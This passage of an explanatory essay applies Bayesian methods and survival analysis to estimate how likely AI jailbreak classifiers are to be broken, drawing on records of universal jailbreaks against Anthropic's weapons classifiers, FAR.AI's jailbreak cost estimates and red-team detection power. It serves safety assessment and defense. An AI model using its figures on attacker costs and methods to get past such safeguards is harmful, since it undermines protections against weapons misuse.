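Attackers found universal jailbreaks for four of six versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Using that record instead would give 0.64, 0.78 and 0.92. But one company built all six versions, and the results aren't tied to a single attacker or budget.

We can also give each set of old data its own weight. Someone who thinks language-model defenses are more relevant might weight them at 0.2 and image defenses at 0.05. The answer would be 0.75, almost the same as with a weight of 0.1 for both. Nearly every defense in both groups broke, so the total weight matters much more than how we divide it.

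A power prior reduces the influence of the academic record but doesn't correct for selection, because whatever influence remains still pulls the estimate toward 96%. Anyone who believes attackers chose weak targets should lower the old break rate before deciding how much weight to give it. Chen and colleagues warn that using old data indiscriminately can bias the result when old and new data conflict. The new record of two breaks in four may conflict with the old record of 50 in 52, though it is hard to tell from four cases.

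### Estimating the weight

The table's middle row depends on a weight that somebody made up. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), statisticians have not settled how much to borrow from past data since the power prior was introduced. Estimating the weight from data would be better, and the usual way to try is with a hierarchical model.

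A hierarchical model gives each group of systems, such as image defenses, language-model defenses or production classifiers, its own break rate. It assumes that these rates come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. The closer together the rates are, the more the estimate for production classifiers depends on data from the other groups. For normally distributed data, a given spread corresponds exactly to a given weight in a power prior, as *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) explains.

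The evidence about the spread comes from the number of groups, not the number of cases within them. Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials of a drug for infectious diarrhea. Each trial had more than 500 patients, and the measured benefit was nearly identical, with risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17. The researchers started by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and their estimate of the weight barely changed after they saw this agreement. They also proved that with this method, even unlimited data in perfect agreement could raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6.

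Four production systems are too few for the same method to determine the weight precisely. Two breaks in four are about nine times as probable at a weight of 0 as at a weight of 1, so the data favor heavy discounting. But if every weight was equally likely beforehand, there is still a 26% chance that the right weight is above one half, and a 32% chance it is below one tenth. Averaging over all the weights gives a break probability of 0.78.

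Chen and colleagues also describe a method that mixes an informed prior with a vague one and uses the new data to reweight them. A simple version starts with even odds that the academic record applies in full or is irrelevant. After two breaks in four, the probability that the record applies falls to 10%, and the estimated break probability is 0.54. This method and the previous one use the same 56 cases, and neither contains an obvious mistake. Their estimates, 0.54 and 0.78, differ only because the methods make different assumptions about how relevance might vary.

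More production cases would shrink that gap. If testers had broken 20 of 40 production systems, the three weights in the table would give 0.50, 0.55 and 0.76, and the data would also be strong evidence against the full weight.

### A red team that finds nothing

Suppose that a red team then attacks the new classifier and finds no universal jailbreak. This could happen because the classifier is breakable and the team missed the weakness, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the team's detection power. Or the classifier may not be breakable, which has probability 1 − *p*. The updated probability that it is breakable is the first of these as a share of the total:

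$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+1-p}$$

The team's failure multiplies the odds of a break by 1 − *d*. A prior of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A test with a detection power of 0.6 cuts them to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 0.88.

| Prior probability of a break | After a null result with *d* = 0.3 | With *d* = 0.6 | With *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
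| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Two people can read the same red-teaming report, agree on how good the test was and still disagree about the classifier because they started with different priors. If a very good test finds nothing, someone who started with a 0.95 probability that the classifier can be broken will still expect a break, while someone who started at 0.5 will be fairly confident that it holds. To lower the probability to 0.10, the first person would need a test that finds nothing despite having a 99.4% chance of finding a weakness if there is one. For the second person, an 89% chance would be enough.

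Conservationists use this formula to decide whether they have cleared an island of rats. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, describe two identical islands, one covered completely with poison bait and the other with large gaps. Equally thorough searches then find no rats on either. Confidence should be higher for the first island because its prior probability of success was higher. By their figures, a manager who starts with a 50% chance of success needs a search with a 90% chance of finding survivors to become more than 90% sure that the rats are gone, while one who starts at 80% needs a search with only a 60% chance.

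Conservationists have a much better record to draw priors from. Ramsey and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,550 eradication events on islands, of which 1,081 succeeded. No comparable list of AI safeguards and their outcomes seems to exist.

If two teams each have a detection power of 0.6 and miss weaknesses independently, their combined detection power is 0.84, and two null results would lower the skeptic's probability of a weakness from 0.95 to 0.75. But teams that try the same public techniques will tend to miss the same weaknesses, so the second null result adds less evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly.

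*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in extreme cases, passing more tests can reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in software if the assessor has only weak evidence that the tests are independent. A very long run without failure may then suggest that the tests were copies of one another rather than that the software is reliable. The same doubt applies to an automated search that sends 100,000 variations on one idea.

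### Measuring detection power

Developers publish hours and numbers of attempts, but the formula requires *d*, the chance that the red team would break a breakable system. If the team has the same skill, access and budget as the stated attacker, *d* is at least one half, because by definition that attacker would succeed at least half the time against a breakable system. A single null result from such a team could leave the skeptic's probability that the system is breakable no higher than 0.90. Giving the team extra advantages would raise *d*, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends doing so because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends separating the team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

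Planting weaknesses is a more direct way to measure *d*. The programmer Harlan Mills proposed this for ordinary software in 1972. Someone adds known errors to a program, and the share of these that testers catch estimates the share of real errors they catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same idea for security flaws. In AI, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) mentions exercises in which one team trained a hidden objective into a language model and other teams tried to detect it.

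For a classifier, a developer could train several copies, each with a different part of the training data left out, and count how many of the resulting gaps red teams find. If they find 6 of 10, the estimate of *d* is 0.6, but with only ten gaps its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. After a null result on the real classifier, the skeptic's probability would then be between 0.76 and 0.93.

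Planted weaknesses also have to be as hard to find as real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) questions how anyone could guarantee this for a neural network. In ordinary software, the method has estimated the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). The jailbreaks that survive a serious red team are almost by definition hard to find, so estimates of *d* from planted weaknesses will probably be too high.

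Old versions of a product avoid that problem because their weaknesses are real, but those weaknesses may be known only because the test being evaluated found them. Anthropic's public contests found universal jailbreaks in three of the four weapons-classifier versions now known to have had them, which suggests a *d* of 0.75, but those three jailbreaks are known because the contests found them. Only the two-stage version's jailbreak was discovered independently, and that version's bounty missed it. A fairer test would give a new team an old version whose jailbreak was never published, and several such trials would be more informative than another thousand hours of testing on the latest system.

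A developer can also estimate *d* from the overlap between two teams' findings. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) explains that software engineers borrowed this method from ecologists, who use it to count animals. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and another finds six, four of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably finds about half of those that exist. That implies 12 in total, of which the two teams have found 10. If both teams look in the same obvious places, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of *d* too high. The method also gives no estimate when neither team finds anything, which is when a developer most wants to know *d*.

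Another trap is that it is easier to find one of dozens of weaknesses than to find the only one. Ramsey and colleagues calculate a search's power by assuming that survivors occupy only one small patch of the island. A cautious developer would likewise ask how often the team would find a jailbreak if the classifier had only one.

Grading errors also lower *d*. The automated graders that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the successful answers across all domains. A team that relies on such a grader can find a working jailbreak and discard it.

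### Hours and dollars instead of yes or no

The event so far assumes a budget of 100 hours, and an attacker with a different budget would require a new *p*. A survival curve covers every budget by giving the probability *S*(*t*) that the system is still unbroken after an amount of effort *t*. The probability of a break within that budget is 1 − *S*(*t*).

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses such curves for AI agents. Its automated attacker tries up to ten strategies in turn on each harmful task, and the paper records which one first succeeds. It also computes a single score by taking the share of tasks broken so far after each strategy and adding up those shares. Suppose the attacker breaks 60% of tasks on each of two agents, always with its first strategy on one and always with its tenth on the other. The success rates are the same, but the scores are 6.0 and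 0.6.

Talokar and colleagues also estimate how much a factor such as the attacker's language multiplies the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. For a production system, the same model could estimate the multiplier for access to a classifier's scores or for a change of subject from biology to hacking.

Survival analysis also deals properly with systems that nobody has broken. If a team stops after 200 hours without success, we know that the breaking time is more than 200 hours but not what it is. Statisticians call such a case censored. The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, uses a censored system for as long as someone was attacking it. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to the time that security flaws in the Linux operating system remain unfixed. With *b* for breaks, it is

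$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_k\le t}\left(1-\frac{b_k}{n_k}\right)$$

where *b_k* is the number of systems that break at effort *t_k* and *n_k* is the number still unbroken and under attack just before. The table works through six invented systems.

| Hours of attack | Systems still in the test | What happens | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | One breaks | 83% |
| 20 | 5 | One breaks | 67% |
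| 25 | 4 | Testers stop on one | 67% |
| 30 | 3 | One breaks | 44% |
| 100 | 2 | One breaks | 22% |
| 200 | 1 | Testers stop on the last | 22% |

An estimated 44% of systems like these would still be unbroken at 30 hours. Leaving out the two censored systems would give 25%, and counting both as permanent survivors would give 50%. The curve also removes the need for a separate update after a null result. If a new system of this kind survives 25 hours of comparable attack, its chance of breaking by 100 hours is (0.67 − 0.22)/0.67, or about 67%.

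The calculation assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to how close the system is to breaking. The curve will make safeguards look too weak if testers give up sooner on systems that seem strong, and too strong if a developer ends a bounty when participants are making progress. A patch also ends the observation, because attackers then face a different system.

Effort has to be measured the same way for every system. The 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's production version are a total across many people, while the 27 hours for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbreaks are an average per person who found one. Plotting both on one axis would make the production version look far stronger than the evidence supports.

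FAR.AI's cost estimates come closer to a real survival curve, because Timm and colleagues applied the same method to four models in five domains. They found no universal jailbreak for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and domain, and they treat those 12 as censored at $14,200. The other 8 broke for less than $600, 4 of them for less than $250. The estimated share unbroken therefore falls to 60% by $600 and stays there.

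Giving a new model a 60% chance of surviving a $10,000 attack on this basis would be a mistake. All eight breaks were in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the curve is an average of two weak models and two strong ones. The developer's identity would be a better guide than that average. The costs are also calculated averages, not amounts that attackers spent.

The curve also depends on the attacker's method. Timm and colleagues' main estimates assume an attacker who runs a cheap check on each candidate before testing it in full. Skipping this check raises the cost in the eight broken combinations to between $719 and about $6,200. With $1,000 to spend, an attacker can expect to break eight combinations with the check but only four without it.

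### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* outlines one kind based on red teaming, but acknowledges that testers can currently measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability better than they can relate that difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to relate the two. They treat safeguards as something that takes attackers time to overcome and ask how many attackers would still carry on, without using the probability of a bypass.

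Their model starts with the yearly risk from novices attempting some large-scale harm:

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

In this formula, *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is now the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards make *p*(*t*) rise later. If a project needs *r* requests to the model, the person makes *Q* requests per day, and getting around the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

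$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose that without safeguards, someone making one request per day would have a 10% chance of success after 60 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, they reach 10% only after 100 days. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that people who would have persisted for 60 days won't persist for 100. *E*(*r*) comes from red-team records, which show how many requests each member got answered after how many hours. Experts have to supply most of the other inputs.

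A bypass probability *p* would be a poor substitute for this curve. Multiplying *p* by the harm an unguarded model could do would treat a jailbreak that takes a year to find like one that takes an afternoon. But the developer has to extrapolate the curve, like any red-team result, beyond the hours the team worked. And if an outsider published a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) would fall to almost nothing for everyone.

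Clymer and colleagues deal with that possibility by assuming it happens. In their simulation, the safeguards suddenly stop working, and with the example values the risk takes about three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attempts take time. A developer who restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below the limit. This argument doesn't require a prior for the break itself, which helps when the prior could be anything from 0.5 to 0.95. However, the developer must notice the break quickly, and the argument works only for harms that take months of help from the model.

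Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, though they think all of them can be made conservative. For instance, the model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts per year, spread evenly over time, but a widely publicized jailbreak could easily attract more attempts.

Anthropic's 2025 forecast is a different kind of published number, because it covers the share of days on which public jailbreaks would work. A developer could make that forecast even if it were nearly certain that its safeguard would break.

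### Objections to a single figure

A reader who sees only the figure 0.74 can't tell how much of it comes from judgment, including that it depends on an arbitrary weight of one tenth and that a different method gives 0.54. Salako and Muhammad describe an approach for safety-critical software, such as nuclear plant protection systems, that avoids choosing one prior. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result.

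Someone might say only that *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95 and that the red team's detection power was between 0.3 and 0.6. After a null result, the probability of a break is then between 0.29 and 0.93, and the cautious figure is 0.93. This range reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, but it is wide, and a developer could fairly object that the worst case would look bad after almost any test.

Salako and Muhammad also point out that whether an assumption is cautious depends on the claim it supports. Assuming a high break rate is cautious when a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but not when it is deciding whether to switch off a classifier that might be working.

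The strongest objection to the beta-binomial model is that it treats the members of a class as interchangeable. FAR.AI's results suggest that they are not, since two developers' models broke easily and two didn't break. If systems fall into strong and weak groups, 0.5 may be the right average but describe every individual system badly. Evidence about which group a new system belongs to, such as the developer's previous results, would then be more useful than a better estimate of the average.

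A rough number is still useful when the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose another round of red teaming costs $200,000 and has a detection power of 0.6, and that finding and fixing a jailbreak would avoid a loss of $10 million. Before subtracting its cost, the round saves $1.7 million on average if the probability of a break is 0.29, and $5.6 million if it is 0.93. Both savings exceed the cost, so the round is worth paying for even if the dispute about priors isn't settled. The dispute would matter under a rule that allowed release only if the probability was below 0.5, because the safeguard could be released at 0.29 but not at 0.93.
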